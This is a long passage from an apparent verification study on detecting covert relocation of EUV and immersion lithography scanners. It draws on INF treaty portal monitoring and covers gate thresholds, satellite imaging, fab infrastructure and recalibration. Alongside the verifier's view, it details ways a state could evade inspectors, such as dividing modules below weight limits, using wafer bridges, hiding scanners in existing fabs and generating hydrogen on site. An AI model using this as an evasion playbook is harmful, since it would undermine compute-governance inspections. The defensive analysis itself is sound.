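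On 1 March 1990, plant officials declared a railcar with a missile inside. The inspectors measured it by hand and asked to X-ray it. The Soviet side refused because it had not accepted that the X-ray machine was ready. The railcar stood under American observation for eight days before plant officials announced that it was leaving, and two more followed it out. The inspectors looked inside the first canister and examined the other two railcars by hand, but X-rayed none of the three. The US secretary of state protested to his Soviet counterpart, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. By the end of the month, the machine was running under revised procedures, according to the Federation of American Scientists history.

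The Soviet objection was about secrecy. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reports that Moscow wanted to be sure the machine would not photograph more of the missile than was necessary to establish its dimensions. A chipmaker would surely object in the same way to X-rays of its equipment. The negotiators of a fab agreement should expect this and agree on the X-ray machine's settings before the post opens. They should also keep a manual method in reserve. During the dispute, the Americans lost only some of their evidence, because they still had tape measures and the right to open a canister, but they could not stop the railcars. A gate post can likewise detect a scanner's departure and prompt a protest, but it cannot prevent the removal.

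Baker finds no known major failure in the INF system or its two strongest successors. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since an undiscovered failure would not be in the record and the posts may never have faced a serious attempt to get a missile past them. According to the same Los Angeles Times report, East Germany turned out to have secretly held 24 SS-23 missiles, a banned type once assembled at Votkinsk. Moscow claimed to have transferred them before the treaty took effect. No gate post could have solved this problem. A portal at a fab likewise could not detect scanners that left before it opened, so its value depends on an accurate first inventory.

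### A threshold for scanner modules

The INF negotiators could base their size test on a missile stage because rocket motors are shipped whole. A scanner can be shipped in pieces, so the test has to detect a piece that the state cannot sensibly divide any further. It also has to use the size of the piece itself, since a state moving a module by road could pack it more tightly than ASML does for air freight.

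The next table applies three possible weight limits to the 700 trucks assumed above. We assume that 140 of them leave with a substantial load. Half of these are tankers or open trucks, which an inspector can mostly judge by looking. The other 70 are closed, and we assume that 60 of them carry more than one tonne, 40 more than three and 10 more than ten.

| Cargo weight that triggers a check | Scanner pieces it would catch | Innocent closed trucks stopped per week |
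| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 tonnes | The heaviest EUV modules; an immersion scanner's main body, if it travels whole | 10 |
| 3 tonnes | Also the complete optics of a low-NA EUV scanner, and probably the largest parts of a divided immersion scanner | 40 |
| 1 tonne | Nearly every module of any scanner | 60 |

The last column is guesswork, and a few weeks of readings from a fab's own weighbridge would be far more useful, but the comparison between the rows probably holds. A 10-tonne limit would create little work and may be enough to detect EUV scanners. Most trucks in the convoy would still pass, because loads in a low-NA move average only five to nine tonnes per truck, but the few carrying the heaviest pieces would trigger the alarm.

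A 10-tonne limit is too high for immersion scanners, because a crew that knew the limit could take enough parts off the largest piece to get below it. A 3-tonne limit would be much harder to evade this way. The projection optics are the natural basis for the limit, since a crew has to keep them whole. A low-NA EUV scanner's optical system weighs about 3.5 tonnes, so it would just exceed 3 tonnes. Nobody seems to have published the weight of an immersion scanner's optics, and the parties to an agreement would need it from ASML or ZEISS before setting the limit.

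Adding a size test would prevent many of the innocent stops. Standard pallets are about 1.2 m by 1 m, so a rule limited to single objects more than 1.3 m across in at least two directions would exclude most palletised goods. It would still cover the low-NA optics, which stand 1.5 m tall before packing. Inspectors would need to open the truck's doors, but not the crates inside. Checking 40 trucks a week at half an hour each would take 20 hours, which a post the size of Magna's could handle easily.

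The remaining crates are harder to inspect, because a chip tool travels in sealed clean film that its owner will not want cut open beside a road. Votkinsk and Magna both had shelters for examining missiles and motors under controlled conditions. A fab post would need a small clean booth and enough warning to have it ready. The later START treaty on long-range weapons required the host to declare covered objects above the size limit at least 30 minutes before they reached the portal, according to the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*.

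### Roads, airports and customs

Beyond the gate, the most revealing thing about a load is its width. Ordinary trailers are about 2.5 m wide. The largest EUV containers are more than 3 m wide, so a truck carrying one would usually need a permit and might need an escort. An immersion scanner may not need an extra-wide truck. The state controls the permit, toll and police records, so in a hidden move they would be useful only if the state later let inspectors read them or somebody leaked them.

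Air freight involves more outsiders. Amateurs routinely track Boeing 747 freighters by the signals the aircraft broadcast. These signals reveal the route and timing but not the cargo, and 747s regularly carry chip equipment to and from Asia. Ground handlers and freight forwarders know more because they need the weight, dimensions and permitted temperature of each container. But a state that can move the scanner between the two buildings by road has little reason to fly it.

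If the scanner crosses a border, an honest customs declaration would stand out because of the machine's price. According to the CTS figures, the immersion scanners China bought in 2024 and 2025 cost about $73 million each. One machine at that price could be visible in the monthly trade statistics of two countries that exchange little chip equipment.

A smuggler would not declare the scanner honestly. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider how auditors might trace AI chips through invoices, air waybills, carrier tracking data and warehouse receipts. They rate these checks as having low effectiveness, because exporters can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures, and they expect the method to work on its own only against opponents of low to moderate sophistication. A government moving its own scanner is more capable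 than that. The records are also hard to access. US export filings, for example, are open to the Commerce Department and customs officers but not to the public, so an inspectorate would need an agreement with each exporting country to see its filings.

Avellar and Grunewald also describe a case that shows how little paperwork proves about where equipment is now. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men put non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers where the real ones should have been, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. A replica scanner would be much harder to pass off, but the original's delivery records would still be genuine.

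### Satellite images

Satellites are the only source that a state cannot block by refusing access to the site. Baker notes that under some treaties the United States and the Soviet Union relied only on satellites, and presumably spies, to track each other's ready-to-use nuclear weapons. Those treaties dealt with things like missile silos and submarines, which are large, distinctive and often visible from above. A scanner is harder to identify from above because it is kept indoors and wrapped before it leaves.

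The sharpest commercial images have a resolution of about 30 cm, so a standard European trailer, 13.6 m long and 2.55 m wide, would cover roughly 45 by 8 pixels. An analyst could recognise a truck, estimate its length and notice a crane beside it, but couldn't tell a scanner module from an etching machine or a full trailer from an empty one. Government satellites take sharper images, but higher resolution doesn't let a camera see through a trailer roof, and many docks are covered.

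Timing is a bigger weakness. Suppose a truck stands outside for two hours during a ten-hour working day, and satellites photograph the site twice that day at random times. The chance that at least one image includes the truck is

$1 - (1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.36$

If cloud spoils half of the images, the chance falls to 19%. Real satellites do worse against a careful opponent, because their orbits are predictable and a crew can load between passes or after dark. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud and detect metal vehicles well, but their images show even less about the cargo than photographs do.

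Even a perfect record of every truck would do little to show whether a scanner had left. At 100 trucks a day, 9,000 would leave during a 90-day gap, and an immersion scanner would account for three to nine of them, at most one in a thousand. A photograph of a truck at a fab is therefore almost worthless by itself. It becomes useful when it fits with other evidence, such as a run of air-suspended trailers arriving at a building that has just acquired a large new power supply, or an employee's account of a bay that was emptied that week. Satellite images are more useful for choosing where to inspect next than for deciding whether a scanner has moved.

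### Moves that never reach the gate

These methods work only if the scanner leaves the site. A scanner moved between two buildings behind the same fence never passes the gate post. If a corridor or a shared subfab connects the buildings, the scanner may never go outdoors, in which case satellites won't detect the move either.

The INF protocol's rules for ordinary inspections of missile bases offer a partial answer. Before searching a building, inspectors could station people at any exit big enough for a missile. They did not have to search a space if the host could show that even the smallest missile could not get in. An agreement on scanners could apply the same rules to the declared building instead of the whole site. Inspectors would measure its doors, freight lifts, floor hatches and connecting bridges, and count as exits only those big enough for the largest scanner part that a crew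 cannot take apart. A cleanroom may have few such exits, since builders try to limit openings. The alternative is to declare every building inside the fence. A move between buildings would then stay within the inspected area, but the host would have to let inspectors into offices, warehouses and unrelated production lines.

Neither solution works if the wafers move and the scanner stays. Fabs already move wafers between machines on overhead tracks, in sealed pods that hold 25 wafers and weigh under 10 kg when full. A covered bridge with such a track could let an undeclared fab next door use the declared scanner. The wafers would cross over to be coated, exposed and developed, then go back for etching. According to second-hand accounts, SemiAnalysis reported a "wafer bridge" of this kind between Chinese fab buildings under different export restrictions, probably in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel,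 Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024). The claim should be treated as unconfirmed, but nothing about such a bridge is technically difficult.

Without a bridge, a van could carry the wafers, but each wafer would need a round trip for every layer that required the better scanner. For an advanced chip, that could mean dozens of trips, each risking contamination and delay. This might be tolerable for a few thousand wafers, but it would work poorly at a factory's normal volume.

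No gate weight threshold will catch a 10 kg wafer pod. Carrying wafers does not add a scanner to the country's total, so the ceiling on chip output from the first inventory still holds, but inspectors can no longer tell which factory's chips the scanner is printing. To find out, they would have to compare the number of exposures in the scanner's log with the number of wafers processed by the declared fab.

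## What the receiving building needs

The building that receives a scanner has to keep it running for years, while the truck that delivers it is on the road for only hours. If that building has to be unusual, an inspector can look for it long after the move. The building has to meet these demands only when the state wants to use the scanner, because a crated scanner needs little more than dry storage at a steady temperature.

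### A floor that hardly moves

An ordinary factory hall would fail the vibration requirement first. Footsteps, pumps and passing trucks shake every floor, and a scanner has to keep its mask, lens and wafer aligned to about a nanometre. Engineers grade quiet floors by five generic vibration criteria, VC-A to VC-E. Each limits how fast the floor may move in any narrow frequency band, mainly between 8 and 80 Hz.

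| Level | Velocity limit (µm/s) | Suitable for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workshop | 800 | Ordinary machinery |
| Office | 400 | Desk work |
| VC-A | 50 | Less sensitive parts of a fab |
| VC-B | 25 | Lithography of about 3 µm detail |
| VC-C | 12.5 | Most lithography and inspection, to 1 µm detail |
| VC-D | 6.25 | Lithography areas of advanced fabs; electron microscopes |
| VC-E | 3.1 | The most sensitive laboratory equipment |

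*Environmental Vibration Criteria*, a guide from the isolation equipment supplier Newport, describes VC-E as difficult to achieve in most places. Scanners generally need VC-D, which is one level less strict. *Factory Integration* (2007), a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, sets VC-D for lithography and measurement areas and VC-A for the rest of the fab. The roadmap, the chip industry's joint forecast, kept VC-D for every year up to 2022, although it expected the finest features to shrink from 65 nm to 11 nm. It predates production EUV scanners, and ASML's site specification doesn't appear to be public, so VC-D is a good guide rather than a confirmed requirement.

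The limit could stay the same because the scanner deals with the remaining vibration itself. A floor vibrating at velocity v and frequency f moves by

$x = \frac{v}{2 \pi f}$

At the VC-D limit and 10 Hz, x is about 100 nm, still far too much for a machine with an overlay of 1.5 nm. But the scanner rests on soft mounts. If the machine would bounce on them at a natural frequency f₀, then well above that frequency the mounts pass on roughly this share of the floor's movement:

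$T \approx \frac{1}{(f/f_0)^2 - 1}$

With f₀ at 1 Hz, about 1% of a 10 Hz vibration gets through, so 100 nm becomes 1 nm. On a floor that barely met the workshop limit, the same mounts would let through about 130 nm, more than three times the width of the finest line an immersion scanner can print in one exposure. This is a simplification, because an image blurs only when the mask, lens and wafer move relative to each other, but it shows roughly why a workshop floor vibrates too much for a scanner.

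Soft mounts amplify vibration close to their own natural frequency, so the floor has to be stiff enough to pass on little slow movement. Brownjohn explains in *Dynamic performance of high frequency floors* that engineers give chip-fab floors high natural frequencies so that the tremor from one footstep dies away before the next. In practice this means a deep, ribbed concrete slab on closely spaced columns.

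The scanner usually stands on a pedestal, a rigid block that rises from this structure through the lighter floor people walk on. *EUV lithography* (Banine, 2013) shows separate pedestals for the scanner and its light source. Builders can also isolate a whole slab from the rest of the building. Amick, Sennewald and colleagues tested a prototype for NIST's measurement laboratories, a 4 by 10 m concrete slab resting on air springs (*Analytical/Experimental Study of Vibration of a Room-Sized Airspring-Supported Slab*).

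If the floor still vibrates too much, active isolation can help. Sensors measure the movement and actuators push the other way. Daeil Systems, which sells such platforms, measured a floor at the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong that moved at 9.03 µm/s and so failed VC-D. The company's platform reduced this to 1.10 µm/s. Daeil ran the test itself, with the equipment switched off, and the platform carried an ASML wafer-inspection tool. A scanner is heavier and has stages that start and stop violently. Even so, a state could probably use active isolation to make a floor that narrowly failed meet the standard, with all the work done indoors.

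A warehouse isn't ruled out either. Workers could saw out part of the ground slab and pour a thicker, separate one under the existing roof, and an outside observer would see only a few concrete deliveries.

### Air, weight and headroom

A 300 mm silicon wafer grows by about 780 nm for each degree Celsius it warms. Learn Semis' *Facilities And Infrastructure*, an unsigned teaching page, gives typical cleanroom conditions as 20–22°C, held to within half a degree, and 40–45% relative humidity, held to within two points. Half a degree would still stretch a wafer by 390 nm, so the scanner controls its own interior far more tightly, and the room only has to be steady enough for that control to work. Humidity matters because dry air would let static charge build up and damp air can spoil the wafer's light-sensitive coating.

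The air also has to be clean, though the room can be less clean than one might expect. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors called for ISO class 6, which allows 35,200 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre. Ordinary indoor air can hold a thousand times as many. The roadmap forecast that fabs would relax this to class 7, which allows ten times as many particles as class 6, from 2012, alongside a change to larger wafers that never happened. It listed sealed wafer pods and clean enclosures inside the machines as ways to work in dirtier rooms, and suggested portable hoods that blow filtered air over a machine during maintenance. A crew could build a cleanroom of this grade inside a larger hall from ready-made panels and filter units.

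Floor load is a smaller obstacle. Intel compares a low-NA EUV scanner to a school bus, which covers about 30 square metres. If the part in the cleanroom weighs 71 tonnes, as Nikkei reported, the average load is around 2.4 tonnes per square metre. That is about eight times what an office floor is designed to carry, but a heavy-duty warehouse slab laid on the ground could bear it.

Ceiling height is harder to improvise. The newest low-NA model is 3.4 m tall, and a crane has to lift modules over or onto it, which is why Intel added 3 m to its standard ceiling in Ireland. A temporary gantry could replace a built-in crane but would need about the same headroom. An immersion scanner is about 3 m tall and fits in most fabs that already make 300 mm wafers.

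### What an EUV scanner needs below the floor

Intel spent 18 months constructing and preparing the building for its Irish EUV scanner, according to Techzine's *Intel and ASML install first EUV lithography system in Europe*. Most of such an installation is out of its operators' sight. The laser, pumps and exhaust equipment in the subfab may take up much more floor area than the scanner above (Engerran, 2021, *Understanding the integrated vacuum challenges of HVM EUV Lithography*).

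In Banine's roadmap, producing 250 W of usable EUV light takes 47 kW of light from the drive laser, an efficiency of about half a percent. The laser also draws far more electricity than it emits as light.

Estimates of the total power agree fairly well. ASML's *A sustainability mindset* (2024) cites an estimate from some seven years earlier of around 1.3 MW per EUV system, including support equipment. *Shining brighter* (van Gerven, 2025) cites figures from the research firm TechInsights of up to 10.2 GWh a year for an EUV scanner and 12.2 GWh for High-NA, which average out at 1.2 and 1.4 MW. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives 5.5 kWh per wafer for the NXE:3800E in 2025, which is also 1.2 MW at that model's rated speed of about 220 wafers an hour.

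Nearly all of this power turns into heat, which cooling water has to carry away. If the water warms by 5°C, removing 1.2 MW takes about 57 litres a second. A cooling tower that removed all the heat by evaporation would lose roughly 40 tonnes of water a day.

The scanner also consumes hydrogen, which protects the mirrors and carries away heat. *Hydrogen Recovery in EUV Lithography* (Bailey, 2023) puts the flow at around 600 standard litres a minute, or about 78 kg a day. A trailer of steel gas tubes typically carries 300 to 400 kg, so one scanner would empty a trailer every four or five days. Pumps in the subfab run continuously to hold the vacuum against this flow. The used gas goes to a burner or to equipment that dilutes it until it can no longer catch fire, then releases it into the air.

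An immersion scanner needs the same quiet floor and much less of nearly everything else:

| Need | Low-NA EUV | Immersion DUV | What shows outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floor | VC-D, with pedestals for scanner and source | VC-D, with a pedestal | Nothing once built |
| Light source | 17-tonne drive laser in the subfab | Small gas laser, in the subfab or nearby | Nothing |
| Power | About 1.2 MW | Probably 0.1–0.2 MW | For EUV, perhaps a new transformer |
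| Cooling | About 1.2 MW of heat | Roughly a tenth of that | Cooling towers or roof units |
| Hydrogen | About 78 kg a day | None | Storage tanks and trailers |
| Vacuum | Large pumps, always running | None for the light path | Nothing |
| Exhaust | Burned or diluted hydrogen | Traces of fluorine, caught in a trap | Almost nothing |
| Ultrapure water | Not used for exposure | A constant supply under the lens | Nothing |
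| Headroom | 3.4 m plus lifting space | About 3 m plus some lifting space | For EUV, perhaps a taller building |

The immersion power figure is the least well supported in the table. It is based on the 135 kVA power unit in Moov's XT:1950Hi listing, and the laser may draw additional power.

### What an outsider could notice

Construction is the best sign because a new building appears in every later satellite image, while a truck may pass between two of them. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors set a target for efficient builders of 9 to 12 months from the first structural concrete to the arrival of the first tool. A state in a hurry might beat that, but probably not by enough to fit the whole job into a short gap between images.

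Power and heat are less distinctive. A 1.2 MW load, which ASML compares to that of a few thousand Dutch homes, would be odd for a quiet warehouse but normal for a cold store, a foundry or a small data centre. Thermal images could show that a building gives off heat, but not which machine produces it. The state also controls the grid records.

Hydrogen deliveries would be stronger evidence, because few light-industrial buildings receive a trailer or two every week. But Bailey, who works for the pump maker Edwards, reports that its recovery system recycles 70–80% of the gas, which would reduce deliveries to one every two or three weeks. The company developed it partly for a customer with no local hydrogen supplier. A state could also eliminate deliveries by splitting water to make the gas on site. At about 55 kWh per kilogram, making the full 78 kg a day would need about 180 kW.

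The power draw that could reveal a scanner is shrinking too. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reduces peak power consumption of EUV tools by 44 percent* (2025), TSMC began rolling out a power-saving programme across its EUV fleet in September 2025. ASML is working on sleep modes and on machines that accept warmer cooling water, which would reduce the need for chillers. Both companies want to save money and energy, not hide anything, but an inspector who kept relying on today's figures would gradually become less able to detect a scanner.

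An observer outside the building can't judge how stiff the floor is or how clean the air is, and can't see the pumps either. Edwards, for example, sells a combined pumping and exhaust unit for EUV subfabs that is less than 2 m high.

### A scanner alone makes no chips

So far the building contains one scanner. To turn its patterns into chips, a fab also needs:

- a track for coating and developing;
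- etchers, and strippers to remove the used coating;
- deposition machines, with polishing machines to flatten the new films;
- furnaces and ion implanters to change the electrical properties of the silicon, and wet benches to clean the wafer between steps;
- measuring tools for overlay, line width, film thickness and defects.

Tom's Hardware's *Each EUV chipmaking tool consumes as much power as a small city* reports that making an advanced chip takes more than 4,000 steps and that a fab contains hundreds of tools.

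Making masks requires an electron-beam writer, which draws the pattern over many hours, and other machines to etch, clean, inspect and repair the plate. This work can happen anywhere, because a courier could carry a set of masks to the receiving building from a legitimate mask shop. A standard plate is 152 mm square and 6.35 mm thick (Lo Magro, 2026, *The High-NA EUV Lithography*), so it weighs about a third of a kilogram.

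A purpose-built site must be much larger than the scanner alone would require, because it also has to house the rest of the equipment. Suppose an immersion scanner averages 200 exposures an hour for 700 hours a month, and each wafer needs 40 of them. The scanner could then support 3,500 wafers a month. At the roadmap's 0.6 to 0.8 square metres of cleanroom for each wafer started per month, this small fab would need 2,100 to 2,800 square metres, plus about three-quarters as much subfab. It would need more space if repeated exposures required extra etching and deposition. If each finished wafer took 1,000 to 2,000 kWh, the site would draw 5 to 10 MW on average, dozens of times as much as its scanner.

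A building of that size is common on an industrial estate, but its power use, chemical deliveries and waste would be unusual. Hundreds of machines would also have to arrive. A state could avoid much of this by doing only lithography there and sending the wafers elsewhere for the other steps, though this would probably work only for small numbers of wafers.

### Moving into a fab that already exists

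A state would probably not need a new building to house the scanner. It probably has fabs that inspectors don't visit, because they make older chips or because nobody declared them, and some may have empty bays. Such a fab already has clean air, chilled water, trained staff and regular truck traffic. A search for new buildings would not find a scanner moved there.

For an immersion scanner, this objection is very strong. The roadmap applied the same VC-D limit to the 65 nm generation as to everything after it, so a lithography floor from 2007 should in principle suit a much newer machine. The Hua Hong measurement shows that real floors don't always meet the standard, and that a fix is commercially available. A fab that makes 28 nm chips usually has immersion scanners already, and another could use the bay, pedestal and pipes of a retired machine.

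The added power would not stand out from the fab's normal consumption. Neither would the power used by any extra pumps for etching and deposition, since vacuum equipment accounts for about 30% of a typical fab's energy use, as Keen, Bailey and colleagues found in *Considerations for cost of ownership in EUV lithography* (2011).

The older fab may lack enough of the right companion equipment. To print 7 nm-class chips, it would need more etching and deposition capacity than a 28 nm line has, some of it higher-grade, and more precise measuring tools. This equipment would arrive over months as ordinary factory freight. Inspectors could learn more from its purchase records, if they could get them from the suppliers, than from anything visible at the site. A fab built for 200 mm wafers would be a much worse destination because its whole production line handles the wrong wafer size.

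An EUV scanner is far harder to fit into an old building. A fab designed for DUV machines probably lacks the headroom, hydrogen supply and subfab space. Techzine exaggerates when it writes that Intel had to build its Irish fab specifically for this machine, since the fab houses a complete production line, but the scanner's needs do affect how a fab is built. A determined owner could clear out other tools, fit a gantry and run new pipes. Some of this work would be visible, particularly a raised roof or a hydrogen yard, and it could easily take longer than the move itself.

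The power connection might not help detect a scanner even here. EUV scanners account for about 11% of a fab's electricity, according to Tom's Hardware. A fab with ten of them at 1.2 MW each would use around 110 MW, and an eleventh would add about 1%, which is well within the normal variation as production rises and falls.

The easiest place to install a stolen EUV scanner is therefore a fab that already runs others, where almost no sign of it would be visible from outside, as with immersion machines. But these fabs are few and well known. TechInsights counted 31 fabs with EUV scanners and expects 59 by 2030, Tom's Hardware reports. An agreement could require states to declare all of them, and any shells under construction that have the height and pedestals for EUV. Hiding an EUV scanner would then require either a conspicuous new building or a difficult conversion.

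New construction still wouldn't prove that a declared scanner had gone there. Chipmakers build fabs for ordinary reasons, and a state planning ahead could finish the building before inspections stopped. But new construction would give inspectors a short list of places to demand access to. That list might cover most of the realistic destinations for EUV scanners, but it would miss the most attractive ones for immersion scanners, because older 300 mm fabs can take them with little change. An agreement that opened only advanced fabs to inspection would leave those older fabs unchecked.

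## Reassembly, calibration and requalification

Once the floor is ready and the crates are inside, the crew has to join the modules, get the light source running and adjust the scanner until it aligns each layer with the one below to within a nanometre or two. Extra people speed up the assembly but help much less with the adjustments, because each adjustment depends on the measurement before it.

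### From crates to a sealed machine

The crates stay shut for about a day, until their contents reach cleanroom temperature. Otherwise moisture from the air would condense on the cold lenses and mirrors. The crew reads the shock recorders and inspects any module that was jolted hard.

Installers assemble an EUV scanner from the bottom up. A crane lowers the module with the wafer stages onto the pedestal, then the one with the projection optics, then the one that carries the mask. The light source attaches at the side. Guide pins might bring a ten-tonne module to within a fraction of a millimetre of its position, and adjustable mounts to within some tens of micrometres. The scanner's own sensors and motors correct the remaining error, so nobody has to place the module to the nanometre. ASML doesn't publish its own figures, so the ones here are typical values for precision machinery.

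The machine also has to stand level. On a slope of 1 mm per metre, gravity would pull a 50 kg stage sideways with a constant force of about half a newton. The motors could easily resist this, but they would give off extra heat in a machine that has to stay at a very even temperature.

Reconnecting the utilities takes longer than disconnecting them, because every joint has to seal. If making and testing each joint takes twice as long as opening it, a crew of 20 that could disconnect an EUV scanner in seven days would need two weeks to reconnect it. The crew can do much of this work while other workers join the modules.

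Technicians then start pumping the air out of the EUV scanner. They spray helium around its joints and look for traces of it inside, which reveal leaks. Removing water takes longer, because it clings to every surface that has been exposed to air and comes off over days, and strong heat would risk damaging the mirrors. EUV light breaks up stray molecules of water and oil, which then tarnish the mirrors or coat them with carbon. Drying takes less time if the crew kept the modules well sealed during transport.

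For an immersion scanner, the crew instead fills the laser beam path with clean nitrogen and flushes the water system until the water is free of bubbles and particles, either of which would print as a defect.

### First light and the optics

First light is the first time an installed scanner produces its working light. In an EUV scanner, this requires nearly all the equipment outside the cleanroom to work at once. Intel describes this equipment at its Irish fab, starting with vacuum pumps and power cabinets in the basement. A 25 kW laser in the subfab fires 50,000 times a second, and its beam travels up into the scanner, where it hits each droplet of molten tin twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a glowing plasma.

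The droplets are about 30 µm across and move at about 80 m/s, so a timing error of a tenth of a microsecond makes the laser miss by 8 µm. The crew adjusts the timing and aim until the plasma sits at the focus of a large collecting mirror, which reflects the light to the scanner's other mirrors. An immersion scanner's laser is a self-contained unit. The crew fills it with gas, switches it on and steers the beam, which probably takes a few days at most.

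First light, which press releases often announce, shows only that the source and its supplies work. The scanner may still be weeks from printing anything. The crew next measures how much the optics distort the image. *EUV Industrialization*, a set of ASML slides (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), describes a sensor in the wafer stage that checks several points across the image in a single scan. Technicians then shift the optics very slightly to cancel the distortion. If the optics moved inside their housing during transport, small shifts may not be enough, and the optics might have to go back to ZEISS.

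### Stages, focus, dose and overlay

The scanner must measure the wafer stage's position to well under a nanometre. The position sensors read fine gratings that have small distortions. To map these distortions, the crew prints a grid of marks, measures where each mark landed and loads the corrections into the software. Calibration data saved at the old site give a good starting point, but new measurements are still needed because the gratings and frames may have settled differently after the move.

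Focus comes next. The image is sharp only within a thin layer, whose depth is roughly

$F \approx \frac{\lambda}{NA^2}$

The depth of focus is about 124 nm for a low-NA EUV scanner, 106 nm for an immersion scanner and 45 nm for High-NA. Wafers are much less flat than that, so the scanner maps each wafer's height and tilts the stage to follow it during exposure. The crew has to calibrate both the height sensor and the plane of best focus.

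Dose is the light energy that reaches each square centimetre of the wafer. ASML rates its EUV scanners at 30 millijoules per square centimetre. The wrong dose makes the lines too wide or too narrow, so the crew adjusts the light until the dose is even across the image and from one exposure to the next.

Overlay takes the longest to get right, and engineers measure it in several ways. Maas and colleagues presented the targets below for the NXE:3800E, the newest low-NA model, before the first machine was finished.

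| Measure | What it covers | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line-width uniformity | Variation in the width of printed lines across a wafer | 0.7 nm or less |
| Dedicated-chuck overlay | How well a layer lands on one that the same scanner printed with the same wafer holder (chuck) | 0.8 nm or less |
| Matched-machine overlay | How well a layer lands on a reference pattern from another machine | 0.9 nm or less |
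| On-product overlay | The same on real product wafers, which earlier processing has slightly warped | 1.4 nm |
| Throughput | Wafers an hour at the rated dose, with a clean collecting mirror | 220 or more |

The matched-machine limit has tightened with each model. It was 1.5 nm for the NXE:3400C and 1.1 nm for the NXE:3600D. Limits are looser for immersion scanners. Nikon, ASML's Japanese competitor, promises 2.1 nm or better between two of its NSR-S636E scanners.

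ASML's matched-machine test uses reference wafers with a pattern already etched into them, so a crew can test a scanner against the standard without a second scanner in the building. But a mover who lacks these wafers has to make some on another scanner of known quality.

Calibration continues after the installation crew leaves. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* page, the scanner measures itself in use and corrects its optics and stages for every wafer. These corrections can compensate for slow drift, and probably for some of the small errors left by a hasty installation.

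### The acceptance test, and what comes after

When the adjustments are done, the customer checks that the scanner meets the contract. *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) describes this acceptance test as a formal check of performance, accuracy and throughput under conditions like those of a working fab. The EXE:5200B, the first High-NA model meant for production, had to reach 175 wafers an hour and an overlay of 0.7 nm.

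Most new scanners undergo a similar test twice, first in ASML's factory and again at the customer's fab. For the NXE:3600D, Maas and colleagues report best matched-machine results between 0.6 and 0.8 nm at both sites. The manufacturer chose these best cases, but they suggest that a good crew can take a scanner apart, fly it elsewhere and rebuild it with almost no loss of accuracy.

When customers are in a hurry, ASML can also skip part of the factory test and do the final testing at the customer's site, which it calls a fast shipment. Optics & Photonics News' *ASML Books Strong Q2 Gains and Record Orders* (2022) reports that this saves up to a month. The practice wasn't rare in 2022, when ASML expected it to delay about €2.8 billion of revenue until the next year (ASML, 2022).

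A state that moves its own scanner can skip the formal acceptance test because it has no contract to satisfy, but it still needs most of the measurements to know whether the machine works well. Even after passing such a test, a High-NA machine may stand idle for fairly long periods of repair and adjustment, as van Gerven (2026) explains in *ASML’s high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase*. In February 2026 these machines were available 80% of the time, and ASML was aiming for 90% by the end of the year.

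Next, the fab matches the scanner to its neighbours. EUV scanners print some layers of an advanced chip and immersion scanners print others, and Raaijmakers reports that the handover between the two types needs particular care. Each scanner slightly distorts its image in its own way, so engineers compare the distortions and adjust one scanner to match the other.

The last step is to requalify each product layer. Engineers expose a test wafer at many combinations of focus and dose, pick the best combination, then run more wafers to check line width, overlay and defects. Checking a single layer takes days. Confirming that the finished chip works takes much longer because the wafer has to go through every other machine in the fab. *Up and Running with Rapidus* (Koike, 2025) gives 120 days as the standard time for a wafer to pass through a conventional fab and 50 days for a wafer given priority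 at every step. Koike runs Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker that markets itself on speed, and claims 50 and 15 days respectively for its own method. With either method, a fab that finds a mistake only in the finished chip loses weeks.

### Corners a careless mover could cut

Errors with independent causes add up as squares. If an NXE:3600D has a matched-machine overlay of 1.1 nm and an on-product overlay of 1.7 nm, which are the figures ASML gives, everything other than the match between machines contributes about

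$\sqrt{1.7^2 - 1.1^2} \approx 1.3 \text{ nm}$

Now suppose a hurried crew stops calibrating when the matched-machine overlay is 3 nm. The on-product figure rises to

$\sqrt{3^2 + 1.3^2} \approx 3.3 \text{ nm}$

As a rule of thumb, overlay should stay within about a fifth of the finest line width. That allows 2.6 nm for the 13 nm lines at the limit of a low-NA scanner, where a careless calibration would ruin many lines, and 4 nm for 20 nm lines, which are closer to what a 7 nm-class chip needs. The tolerance is tighter when a fab splits one pattern into several exposures, because a misplaced exposure changes the gaps between lines.

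Small losses at each layer compound. If a share y of the chips survives each critical layer and there are n such layers, the share that survives all of them is

$Y = y^n$

If a fab loses 1% of its chips at each of 20 critical layers, 82% remain, and if it loses 3% at each, 54% remain. These losses lower d, the number of good chips on a finished wafer, in the formula for the ceiling on chip output. A commercial fab would struggle to accept a loss of nearly half, but a state that wanted chips it could not otherwise get might accept it and keep improving the calibration during production.

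The costs below are estimates.

| Shortcut | Likely cost |
| --- | --- |
| Not matching the scanner to others | Nothing, if it prints all the critical layers itself; otherwise several nanometres of overlay |
| Coarse calibration of the stages | Perhaps a fifth to a half of the good chips, depending on the design |
| Running the source below full power | Fewer wafers an hour, but no loss of yield |
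| No long reliability run | More stoppages in the first months |
| Too few test wafers per layer | A real chance of scrapping the first production lots |
| Pumping down too briefly | Gradual loss of light as the mirrors tarnish, and a costly repair |
| Poor cleaning of the mask area | A particle on the mask spoils the same spot in every exposure |

The first shortcut suits a covert fab very well. A small line with one good scanner would send every critical layer back to that machine anyway, preferably to the same wafer chuck, so only the dedicated-chuck overlay figure would matter. Commercial fabs avoid tying wafers to one machine because the wafers then queue for it while other machines sit idle.

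### Intel's scanner from Oregon to Ireland

The best-documented relocation of a used EUV scanner is Intel's move of a low-NA machine from its development fab in Oregon to Fab 34, a new plant in Leixlip, Ireland.

Intel began work on Fab 34 in 2019. Besides the 18 months of building work, Engineers Ireland counts 20,000 hours spent preparing for the scanner's arrival, about a year's work for ten full-time workers. The first tool, a resist track, arrived on 12 January 2022. A typical Intel fab holds about 1,200 tools, according to Intel (2022).

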